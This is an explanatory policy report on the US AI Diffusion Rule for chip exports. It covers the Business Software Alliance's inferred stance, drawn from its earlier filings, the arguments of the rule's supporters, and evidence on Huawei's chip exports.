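# The Business Software Alliance and the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule

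## What the AI Diffusion Rule required and whom BSA represents

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export control regulation on the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models, and on the most powerful models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced it on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, under the title *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with many exceptions. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply but never had to, because BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

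The Business Software Alliance (BSA) is a trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses. Some of its members train AI models, and some buy AI chips in bulk for data centres abroad. BSA gave its views on chip exports in filings on the controls that came before and after the rule, but no BSA filing on the rule itself is known.

### Export licences and the controls before 2025

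An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. In the United States, the exporter applies to BIS under *Part 748* of the bureau's regulations, names every party to the transaction and waits for a decision. The same controls can apply when a foreign owner ships the item to another country or transfers it to someone else in the same country. They also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, which is how US law applies to chips made in Taiwan.

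BIS states in advance how it will treat licence applications. Under a "presumption of approval", an applicant can expect to get the licence unless BIS finds a problem, while under a "presumption of denial" they can expect a refusal unless there is a good reason to approve. A "licence exception" lets an exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying for a licence.

In October 2022 BIS began to require licences to send advanced AI chips, and the equipment that makes them, to China or to certain blacklisted entities. In October 2023 it revised the technical thresholds and extended the chip controls to more countries of concern. The new rules also required firms headquartered in China to have a licence for these chips wherever in the world they wanted to install them.

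The earlier controls covered chips going to places and companies that the U.S. government distrusted, where even small numbers mattered. The January 2025 rule dealt with large numbers of chips going to everyone else. BIS reasoned that training a frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability, takes thousands of chips in one cluster, so limiting cluster size would also limit who could train such a model.

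### The worldwide licence and the three tiers

The rule measured chips by "total processing performance", or TPP, which Tom's Hardware defines in *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* as a chip's speed times the bit length of its operations. The new worldwide licence requirement covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips above 1,600 if they had enough performance for their area. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres could still be exported to most of the world without a licence, as could chips moving through the supply chain for manufacture or storage.

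What happened next depended on the country. Lawyers came to speak of three tiers.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies there could receive chips without a licence after signing a one-time certification, in which they promised, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group. Their headquarters and any parent company's headquarters also had to be in the group, so a data centre in Germany with an Indian parent company could not use this licence exception.

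The embargoed tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Perkins Coie lists 22 of them, including China, Russia and Iran, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for this tier.

The middle tier covered all remaining countries, which made up most of the world and included India, Brazil, Singapore, Switzerland and Poland. BIS set a cap of 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 combined. Licence applications had a presumption of approval up to the cap and faced a policy of denial beyond it. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could have its country's cap raised by up to 100 per cent. Each application had to include a real purchase order, and a licence would generally last one year.

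Small orders were exempt from both the licence requirement and the cap. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year if the seller shipped directly and notified BIS. Ordering through subsidiaries did not raise this limit, because the regulation defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company.

### Validated end users

A company that wanted to build on a larger scale could ask BIS to approve it in advance as a validated end user. If approved, it could receive chips without a licence for each shipment, and its chips would not count against any country's cap. The rule created two versions of this status.

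Companies from top-tier countries could apply to become universal validated end users, a status that would let them build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries under a single approval. According to the BIS announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), such a company had to keep at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its chips in the United States. These percentages applied to the combined holdings of the company, its parents and its subsidiaries, so the number of chips it could place abroad rose only in proportion to that total.

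Companies from any country outside the embargoed group could apply for national validated end user status, which covered one country at a time. Each company's allowance in each country was 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025, rising in steps to 5,064 million in 2027. BIS set these amounts to keep clusters built under this status about twelve months behind the size it thought a frontier model would need.

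The conditions of approval, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces in full, ran to 19 numbered paragraphs. Operators had to meet the strictest level of the US government's cloud security programme, vet everyone with unescorted access to the building, report their chips to BIS twice a year and remove advanced Chinese chips from their supply chains. Applicants for national status also had to submit a list of current and potential customers.

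### A worked example: 20,000 chips in a middle-tier country

Suppose an American cloud company wants to install 20,000 H100-class chips in a middle-tier country. The H100 is an Nvidia data centre chip from 2022 that still powers some of the largest American AI data centres, according to IFP, a US think tank. The rule's country cap is 790 million TPP (total processing performance). *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, equates this cap to roughly 50,000 H100s. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, so the order would use about 316 million TPP, or 40 per cent of the cap.

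| Route | Limit | Limit in H100-class chips | Do 20,000 chips fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | About 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country, 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000 | Yes, using 40% of the cap |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP per company per country, rising to 5,064 million | About 40,000, rising to about 320,000 | Yes, outside the cap |
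| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one middle-tier country | Depends on the company | Yes, outside the cap, if it owns about 286,000 or more |

Under an ordinary licence, the company shares the cap with everyone else who needs a licence for that country. If others have already used 35,000 chips' worth, only 15,000 remain. National status gives the company its own allowance, and the order would use about half of it even in the first quarter of 2025. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that a company's chips stop counting towards the country cap once it gains either status.

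The universal route suits the very largest firms. A company may place no more than 7 per cent of its chips in any one middle-tier country, so it must own the equivalent of about 286,000 to place 20,000 there. At that size it could reach the limit in three such countries but not in a fourth, because 28 per cent would exceed the 25 per cent it may place outside the top tier in total.

Under the ordinary route, one clause of the regulation gives a presumption of approval to any applicant headquartered in a top-tier country and does not mention a cap. The next clause applies the cap to exports "to or within" middle-tier destinations. An American company building in a middle-tier country fits both clauses. BIS explained that the company's licensed chips would have counted towards the cap, but the text is unclear about whether a full cap would have stopped the company from getting more.

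### Model weights and remote access

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. The rule was the first to require export licences for them. It covered only closed weights, which the developer has not published, from models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. BIS chose training computation as a rough proxy for capability. The rule also exempted any closed model less capable than the best model with published weights, so the effective threshold would have risen as published models improved.

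Companies from top-tier countries did not need a licence to store controlled model weights in their own facilities in any country outside the embargoed group, if the site met the security conditions. BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for recipients from other countries. The control also covered weights that foreign developers produced on chips subject to US export law.

The rule mostly did not regulate remote access, meaning the use of AI chips over the internet by someone who never takes possession of them. BIS said its strategy targeted the physical location of chips and model weights, and that it was placing no new restrictions on user applications or on application programming interfaces, through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and receives answers. A bank in Brazil, for example, could have kept using an American model that ran in Virginia.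 Validated end users could also rent out chips for running models, and BIS promised not to forbid this unless it put equivalent limits on computing power inside the United States.

The rule governed where chips could be located, and it affected remote use only for frontier-scale training. Cloud companies that received chips under the top-tier exception, or as validated end users, could not rent them to customers from outside the top tier to train a model above the weights threshold unless BIS agreed. BIS also warned providers of infrastructure as a service, which rent out raw computing power on which customers run their own software. If such a provider helped a customer from outside the top tier train a model of that size, the finished weights might leave the country without a licence, and the provider might share the blame. BIS told providers to ask such customers about their plans. These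 restrictions were narrower than a general control on cloud services, and much of BSA's argument about cloud controls depends on this distinction.

### The timetable

BIS issued the regulation as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public has commented on it. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January. Exports began to count towards the country caps immediately, but most duties applied only from 15 May 2025, and the strictest security conditions for data centres only from 15 January 2026.

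Comments were due by 15 May 2025, the day companies had to start complying. The official record of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) shows 67 comments.

### BSA and its members

BSA, also known as BSA | The Software Alliance, describes itself as the global trade association of the enterprise software industry and works in more than 20 markets. In March 2025, midway between the rule's publication and its compliance date, Punchbowl News reported in *BSA Urges Lawmakers to Exclude Cybersecurity Scope in AI Regulation* (2025) that it represented Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI and Adobe, among others. Adobe reports paying BSA $875,000 a year. BSA also represents companies that are not leading AI developers, such as Autodesk, Docusign and Siemens, whose chief executives joined its campaign for AI adoption that autumn, as BSA announced in *BSA Member CEOs Speak Out on AI Adoption* (2025).

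The four companies that Punchbowl News named are mainly buyers and users of chips rather than sellers, and their interests in the rule differed. Microsoft and Oracle rent out computing power from data centres around the world, so the caps and the 7 per cent limit directly affected where they could build. OpenAI trains closed models of the kind that the control on model weights was aimed at, and the rule would have set conditions on where it could store them. Adobe sells applications that customers use over the internet. A country cap would probably have required no paperwork from Adobe, but it could have made computing power near its customers scarcer or more expensive.

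BIS accepted part of this commercial case in the rule, finding that American developers might need to build large clusters and store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. BSA had already raised its members' concerns about chip controls with BIS in a 2023 filing.

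## What BSA argued about chips, cloud services and allies

BSA appears to have made no public statement on the AI Diffusion Rule between the first reports of a draft in December 2024 and the rule's rescission in May 2025. None of the policy filings it lists for those months names the rule in its title. Its arguments about chip exports come from two filings, one from December 2023 on chip controls and one from April 2024 on the checks that cloud companies make on their customers. Both predate the rule, so any view of its provisions drawn from them is an inference, not a position BSA took.

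### BSA's statements in early 2025

In early January, BSA wanted the Justice Department to reopen public comment on parts of a different regulation, which covered bulk sensitive data (Mitchell, 2025, *BSA Continues Push for Changes as DOJ Finalizes Bulk Data Rules*).

Victoria Espinel, BSA's chief executive, addressed export controls in a letter to the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, which BSA (2025) dates to 3 March. One of her five recommendations was to strengthen export control through BIS, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trade group urges Commerce secretary to support the work of subagencies* (2025). She also wanted the department to bring allies "toward a consistent approach" that would give American companies fair access to foreign markets. Nextgov/FCW's account does not mention the AI Diffusion Rule or any recommendation about which controls to keep.

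Nine days later BSA filed comments on the White House's planned AI Action Plan. BSA (2025) summarised the comments as five recommendations on federal use of AI, research and infrastructure, international engagement, the workforce and copyright. Export controls are not on the list, although the international item calls for digital trade policies that keep American businesses competitive. Mitchell (2025), in *BSA Urges White House to Advocate for Streamlined Standards, International Engagement*, highlighted BSA's request for one harmonised standard of AI governance instead of separate rules from every agency and all 50 states.

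In a position paper of 24 April, *Safeguarding US Technology Leadership Via Digital and Economic Security Agreements* (2025), BSA proposed that the US Trade Representative negotiate an agreement with Japan covering AI, quantum technology and cybersecurity, and then digital agreements with the United Kingdom and other close allies. Japan and the United Kingdom were both in the rule's top tier, so the proposal would have done little for India, Poland or Singapore, where the caps applied. On 7 May BSA (2025) wrote to the Commerce Department about semiconductors, but as part of an investigation of chip imports, which concerned tariffs.

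### Complex licensing and early consultation

BSA explained its thinking most fully in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), its response to the October 2023 revision of the chip controls. It began by supporting BIS's mission, then quoted the bureau's own commitment to avoid harming American competitiveness "without any appreciable national security benefits". BSA could therefore hold the bureau to the standard that a control that takes business away from American companies should improve national security.

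BSA complained that BIS kept adding licensing requirements, each more complex than the last, and that companies could not be sure what the law required. It said this disrupted business and led to job losses, but gave no figures and no example of a lost contract. It also asked BIS to consult companies routinely, and as early as possible when planning controls. Companies commit to land, digital infrastructure and supply contracts months or years ahead, so a sudden change in the rules can waste money they have already spent.

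The complaint about complexity would apply to much of the AI Diffusion Rule. A universal validated end user, for example, would have had to track its chips across every parent and subsidiary to stay within the percentage limits. The one-year term of an ordinary licence would also have been a poor fit for the long planning periods BSA described. The complaint is much weaker for the top-tier exception, which required a one-time certification, and the small-order exception, which required a notice to BIS.

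BSA's request for early consultation would apply to how BIS made the rule, which took effect before the public could comment. But this objection is only to procedure, since BIS could have consulted widely and still published the same country caps.

### Whether renting out computing power is an export

In 2023, BSA understood that BIS was considering new limits on remote access to AI chips. In response, BSA cited three advisory opinions in which BIS had explained how its regulations applied to cloud computing.

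In the 2009 opinion, BIS said that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider does not ship or transmit anything to the user. In 2011 it concluded from this that such a provider is not an exporter, and so does not make a "deemed export" either. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. In 2014 BIS applied the same reasoning to a foreign user who sends data to an American server and gets the processed data back. It found no export of software, but said there might be an export of technology.

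BSA called these opinions legal precedents and urged BIS to reaffirm them, but they are interpretations of regulations that BIS can amend. If remote use is not an export, a Chinese company may be able to rent the same chips that it cannot buy. The fact that such rentals are legal would not make them safe, so BSA needed, and made, a separate argument about which users were dangerous.

BIS mostly kept to the principle behind BSA's three opinions, since it controlled where chips were and left ordinary remote use alone. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, however, described the rule as going beyond hardware to close gaps in access to cloud computing, which would make the opinions seem directly relevant.

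Where BIS did restrict cloud companies, it used two legal routes that the opinions do not clearly block:

- **Model weights.** If a foreign customer trains a frontier model on rented chips and then sends the weights home, something does cross a border. The 2009 opinion depends on nothing being sent, so it gives little help to a provider that BIS accuses of assisting the transfer.
- **Conditions on chips.** The restriction on renting out chips for frontier-scale training does limit a service. BIS imposed it, however, as a condition of exporting the chips, and nobody disputes that shipping a chip abroad is an export.

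BSA could still have objected that the condition on chips defeated the purpose of the opinions. The opinions are irrelevant to the country caps, which concerned physical shipments, so BSA's most detailed legal argument applies to only a small part of the rule.

### Named users or whole countries

BSA accepted that more controls might be justified for the military use of advanced AI chips by military end users and organisations on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign parties subject to special licensing requirements. It asked BIS to name these customers so that cloud companies would know whom to refuse.

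What BSA strongly opposed was a ban on remote access for entire countries. It gave three reasons:

- Users in China, and multinational companies doing business there and elsewhere, would have more reason to choose Chinese providers of infrastructure as a service.
- China might develop its own AI chips faster.
- A ban might encourage the theft of foreign technology.

BSA offered no evidence for these predictions in the filing. In *BSA and Industry Say US Tech Leadership Hurt By Commerce Export Controls*, Weber (2024) summarised BSA's position as a warning that overly broad controls would jeopardise American leadership instead of promoting it.

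A list of named users works only if the government knows who they are. A listed company can buy through an unlisted subsidiary, and BSA noted that BIS would have to decide how to treat subsidiaries. BSA also suggested that controls made less sense where evidence showed that a listed customer's use was not military. A cloud provider would find that hard to establish. BSA told the Commerce Department a few months later that providers cannot tell what large customers do with their computing power.

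Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of control in the AI Diffusion Rule: by destination, by volume and by end user. BSA's reasoning would count against the control by destination, under which a cloud company from Singapore faced a cap because of where it was based, whatever its record. It would partly support the validated end user programme, in which BIS judged companies one at a time. However, BSA wanted BIS to list the customers that companies must refuse and let companies serve everyone else, while the programme listed the companies that had permission to build.

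BSA's 2023 filing does not address how many chips each country should be allowed to buy. The earlier controls set no such limits, so BSA had no reason to discuss whether 50,000 H100s was too few for India. Its reasoning also would not undermine the presumption of denial for China, because BSA objected to a countrywide ban on remote access and did not ask BIS to allow more chip sales to Chinese buyers.

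BSA took a similar view of controls based on nationality. It praised BIS for exempting deemed exports from the October 2023 rule. Without that exemption, it said, American companies would have needed a licence for each foreign researcher working with advanced AI technology, and Chinese researchers would have faced a presumption of denial. BSA expected that many of them would then have left for home or a competing country. This concern would apply to the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights only if BIS treated a foreign employee's access to weights inside an American laboratory as an export.

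### Business software and foundation models

Most BSA members sell finished applications. BSA defended these applications in the longest part of its 2023 filing, listing software for sales, human resources, accounting, design and cybersecurity, among other uses. An American multinational typically buys such a service once, and its staff log in from many countries. A broad control on "cloud services" could therefore cut off an American company's own employees.

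BSA's main technical claim was that customers cannot use these products to build a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that others can adapt to many tasks. Some of the products let customers train models, for example to predict which sales contacts are likely to lead to a deal. But BSA said they supply far too little computing power for a foundation model and are designed only for narrow commercial tasks. It made a similar claim about platform as a service, in which customers build their own business applications with the provider's tools. BSA also argued that software as a service involves no export of software, and that this kind of software rarely needs strict controls when companies do export it.

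The claim is persuasive for payroll software, but it does not cover everything that BSA's members sell. Microsoft and Oracle also rent out raw computing power, which a customer would need to train a large model. BSA was also inconsistent, saying at first that business software posed "little risk" to national security and concluding that it posed "no risk".

BSA (2024) returned to the distinction in comments on a proposed Commerce Department rule for infrastructure as a service. The rule would require American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large AI training runs. It defined the covered services as those on which customers can run software that is "not predefined". BSA read this definition as excluding software as a service and platform as a service, where the provider supplies the software. It agreed with that result but asked for an explicit exclusion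 and proposed wording for it. It argued that reports from such companies would be of little use, and that requiring them would put American companies at a disadvantage against European and Asian rivals.

BSA would have found little in the AI Diffusion Rule to oppose in defence of business software, because BIS did not restrict user applications and directed its warnings at providers of infrastructure as a service. The caps risked indirectly harming companies like Adobe by making computing power scarcer, but BSA did not raise this concern in either filing.

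Neither filing addressed the export of model weights. OpenAI had become a BSA member by March 2025 but does not appear in the membership lists attached to the filings. BSA's assurance that its members' *typical* products could not produce foundation models does not help a member whose main business is producing them.

### Checks on cloud customers

In its 2024 comments, BSA said customer checks could play an important role if the government aimed them at the most capable models. It suggested that providers should file AI reports only when a foreign customer used a very large, defined amount of computing power for training, such as 10^26 operations.

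BIS later chose the same number for its control on model weights. BSA had acknowledged that this threshold would catch some harmless work, because a provider cannot tell what a customer is using its computing power for, and that it would miss powerful smaller models. BSA still considered it more objective than the vague criteria in the proposal. Attacking the threshold in 2025 would have been awkward for BSA, although accepting it for a reporting requirement is very different from accepting it for an export licence.

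Several of BSA's practical objections in 2024 have close counterparts in the AI Diffusion Rule:

| BSA's objection in April 2024 | Where it would apply in the AI Diffusion Rule (inference) |
|---|---|
| Providers often do not know what customers are training, so customers should report it themselves | BIS's advice that providers ask certain customers about their plans |
| Checking who owns every customer means searching records and reading documents in many languages | The limits on frontier-scale training for customers from outside the top tier |
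| Giving the government broad information about customers damages trust in American companies | The list of current and potential customers that applicants for national validated end user status had to submit |
| Companies need deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal when they apply for an exemption | Applications for validated end user status |

As background to the last row, the department had proposed exempting providers from the identity checks if they followed good security practices. BSA applauded the idea but wanted the exemption to follow automatically from meeting recognised standards, such as an international cybersecurity certificate, without a formal application. By the same logic, BSA could have accepted the idea behind validated end users, that secure operators deserve lighter treatment, while objecting to case-by-case approval. It is harder to guess whether BSA would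 have accepted the actual security conditions, because they were much stricter than those for a standard certificate.

BSA also asked the department to consider, before imposing special restrictions, whether diplomatic efforts had been exhausted and whether customers would move to foreign providers. It wanted the United States to explain the rule to its partners and work with them on an international framework for reporting advanced models. The same approach to the AI Diffusion Rule would favour negotiating before a cap took effect. BIS instead set the caps first and offered to raise them for governments that gave security assurances.

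Still, BSA suggested that the department exempt lower-risk governments from the checks when those governments were the customers. This exemption is much narrower than a ranking of whole countries for chip exports, but it is evidence that BSA would not have objected to tiers on principle.

### Trade groups and BSA members on the rule itself

Other technology groups criticised the rule directly. On 20 December 2024, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Information Technology Industry Council and the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote to the White House about the draft. BSA did not sign the letter, which SIIA published as *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024).

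The five groups objected most strongly to the country caps. They expected governments in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East to conclude that the United States was holding back their development, and to turn to suppliers with links to the Chinese state. They also doubted that the caps could work, because an exporter would need worldwide sales data, including its competitors' sales, to know how much of a cap remained. The published rule partly addresses this objection, because BIS would apply the cap when deciding on licences. But an exporter planning a data centre would still have struggled to know how much of the cap its competitors had used.

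The groups also protested that BIS had reportedly labelled the rule "not economically significant", although the AI industry was worth many times the $200 million threshold. The threshold applies to a regulation's yearly effect on the economy, so the industry's size is only loosely relevant, but a limit on chip sales to most of the world could plausibly have exceeded the threshold.

Six groups wrote to President Biden on 13 January 2025, the day BIS announced the rule. Their letter, which the National Foreign Trade Council published as *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), was mainly about procedure. They accused the administration of rushing out technical regulations in its last days and leaving its successor to deal with any mistakes. Only the Information Technology Industry Council and the Semiconductor Industry Association signed both letters, and BSA signed neither. The groups' complaint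 about consultation resembles one BSA made in 2023, but BSA's was milder and concerned earlier controls.

Individual groups stressed their own members' interests. CCIA (2025) objected to the caps and to the "stringent requirements" on American cloud companies and data centres, which it expected to hamper American firms abroad. Export Compliance Daily reported in *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that foreign cloud companies were expanding in emerging markets and would gain from a complicated American system. The association also questioned whether BIS could run the system while the Trump administration was cutting the bureau's budget by 10.5 per cent.

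TechNet, a network of technology executives, wrote to Lutnick on 20 March, less than three weeks after Espinel did. In its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), TechNet accepted that export controls have a vital role and asked the new administration to review the rule. It argued that overly broad controls would hand critical digital infrastructure markets to foreign competitors, including China. BSA had made a similar prediction about remote access in 2023, but this does not show that it shared TechNet's view of the rule.

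Among BSA's largest members, Oracle attacked the whole framework, while Microsoft wanted the government to remove the caps and the second tier but keep the security standards for data centres. Their commercial interests may explain some of the difference. Strict standards are easier for a very large cloud company to meet, and the 7 per cent limit favoured companies that already owned many chips.

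Microsoft's position is closer than Oracle's to BSA's 2024 comments, in which BSA favoured lighter treatment for providers that met recognised security standards. A letter rejecting the framework outright would have suited Oracle better than Microsoft, which could be one reason BSA did not sign the joint letters. BSA has not given a reason, and trade groups decline to sign letters for many reasons, including lack of time.

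## The case for the rule and the evidence on the disputed points

The trade groups that criticized the AI Diffusion Rule wrote mostly about lost business, while its defenders worried more about where American chips ended up. The defenders argued that controls aimed at China alone were failing because Chinese buyers could get the chips through other countries, and that the American lead in AI would weaken if companies built their largest data centres abroad.

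### Diversion and trusted hands

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began its case for the rule with what future AI models might do, citing in the rule's text a 2024 assessment by the Director of National Intelligence. The assessment said AI could support powerful cyber operations and mass surveillance and help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction. BIS also expected the same models to bring large benefits "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in the BIS announcement that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries while American AI spread elsewhere.

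Diversion occurs when a buyer in a permitted country passes chips on to a forbidden one. Before 2025 exporters could ship AI chips to much of the world without a licence, so BIS had no routine way to check who was buying them. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains how a worldwide licence requirement would have changed this. By restricting exports everywhere and then granting exemptions, BIS gained leverage to make data centre operators track their chips and report on them. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, adds a diplomatic motive, which is that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates wanted many more chips and had their own foreign policy ambitions.

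The Bureau of Industry and Security also addressed complaints about uncertainty, describing its three years of caps as a roadmap that would make planning easier. However, it declined to set caps for later years, so the roadmap was of limited use to a company whose data centre would run into the 2030s.

The argument about diversion fits the rule better than the argument about weapons. BIS did not control models with published weights, which a terrorist group can download as easily as anyone else.

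### Anthropic's evidence and proposals

The AI developer Anthropic strongly supported the rule and asked the Trump administration to keep it. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (29 April 2025) starts from the observation that models improve when trained with more computing power. Anthropic expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027, so it thought controls would matter most if they began at once. It estimated that by 2027 countries limited to older chips could pay ten times as much to train a model. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would have gained commercially if they had fallen behind.

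As evidence that earlier controls had worked, Anthropic cited an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that since late 2021 American labs had increased their training computation fivefold each year and Chinese labs threefold. But BIS did not impose its main chip controls until October 2022, so they cannot explain the start of the slowdown. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave better evidence when he named the embargo on high-end chips as his company's main constraint.

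The smuggling cases Anthropic cited vary in strength as evidence. The most serious is an alleged $390 million scheme in Singapore, which Anthropic said had supplied DeepSeek with servers containing Nvidia chips. Another involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million that went to China through a South Korean company. That is about $230 per chip, while an H100 costs more than $23,000 by Anthropic's own figures, so few of them can have been chips the rule covered. South Korea was also in the top tier, so the caps would not have applied.

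Anthropic warned that any delay would invite stockpiling. Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls, before the United States restricted it in April 2025. The orders were legal, but they suggest that buyers rush when they expect a new control. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, 366 per cent more than a year earlier. The increase may reflect a similar rush, though Malaysia's growing data centre industry could account for some of it.

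Anthropic proposed four changes:

- **Movement between tiers.** Countries with strong data centre security and export controls could move up and receive more chips.
- **Agreements with governments.** A country at high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement before it could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. It would have to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.
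- **A lower limit for small orders.** Anthropic wanted to reduce the small-order exception, which it valued at some $40 million per buyer, but left the number to the government's End-User Review Committee.
- **More money for BIS.** Anthropic asked for more funding and staff resources for enforcement.

The first two proposals would have made the tiers more flexible, while the third would have tightened an exception that helped ordinary commercial buyers.

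### Supporters of a simpler rule

Others shared the rule's aims but wanted it changed. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, called for a "strong, streamlined successor" in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It wanted the United States to steer computing power towards itself and its partners, protect important models stored abroad, and set strict import limits for any country, ally or not, that failed to uphold American controls. IAPS conceded that broad or complex regulations can hamper legitimate trade and strain international cooperation.

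IAPS blamed weak enforcement for much of what had gone wrong. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had reportedly made enough silicon for a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips despite sanctions. Country caps would not have prevented that, because they limited sales of finished chips. IAPS recommended location verification, technology that lets a seller or regulator confirm roughly where a chip is.

On 31 July 2025, after BIS had announced the rule's rescission, Senators Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) and Mike Rounds (Republican) wrote to the Commerce and State Departments about its replacement (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They agreed with critics that the rule was "overly complicated and burdensome", but wanted to keep its incentives for companies to hold most of their frontier training capacity in the United States, along with strong security requirements for data centres abroad. They feared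 that foreign subsidies would draw AI infrastructure overseas, as had happened with chip manufacturing, where the American share of world production fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent.

Since 2022, 72 per cent of computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The senators could still be right, because this cumulative figure might not show a recent shift abroad, and chip manufacturing took decades to move.

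### Forecasts about a rule that never applied

BIS dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply, so it never blocked a sale under a country cap or cut off a smuggler's supply. The critics' forecasts of lost sales and the defenders' forecasts of security gains are therefore both untested. Later events can only test the assumptions behind these forecasts, such as whether Huawei had chips to sell.

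### Would buyers have turned to China?

In April 2025 seven Republican senators warned the Commerce Secretary that the caps would push middle-tier buyers towards China's "unregulated, cheap substitutes", or lead companies there to develop their own technology. Senator Roger Wicker's office published their letter in *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Anthropic, by contrast, thought countries that wanted large amounts of computing power would have to accept American conditions, because Chinese chips were scarce and inferior.

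Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is still far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, when Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips, and that it will make 1.5 million in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also weaker, so its projected 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

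Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is an example of the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, puts its capacity at about 81,000 H100s. That is 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

But Huawei could have won customers in capped countries without matching Nvidia. Horinger alone has more computing power than the basic country cap of about 50,000 H100s, and Huawei's 2026 output would be 17 times that cap. The critics' forecast therefore depends on how many chips Huawei can spare for export.

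Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei shelved the rollout in September 2026 because Chinese demand exceeded supply, so it seems to have had few chips to spare. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, expects China's shortage to get worse as demand grows.

Huawei's attempts to sell abroad have produced more announcements than sales:

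| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | A Malaysian deputy minister announced an AI project using Huawei chips, and her office then retracted the remarks about Huawei |
| July 2025 | Huawei offered a few thousand older chips to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, with no deals completed |
| June 2026 | Huawei was considering Ascend chips for Latin America |
| September 2026 | Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei chips for a $494 million national AI project but had signed nothing |
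| November 2026 | Huawei began renting out computing power from its newest chips to overseas customers |

TrendForce (2025) described plans by a Malaysian company and a Chinese partner to install 3,000 processors by 2026, but Huawei told Fortune (2025) that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market* reports the July 2025 offers, and Patrick's (2026) *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* reports the Latin American plans.

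The Malaysian project of 2026 is the most important of these. Stan (2026) notes in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before. Malaysia was considering them even though it faced no cap, so caps are not the only reason a country might turn to Huawei. But Washington had warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend 910C anywhere could break American export rules. That warning may have put off other buyers, so Huawei's weak sales are poor evidence that its chips lack appeal.

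Foreign customers can use the rental service described in TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) without buying Huawei chips. The service is closer to what BSA feared in 2023, when it warned that controls on remote access would help Chinese cloud providers.

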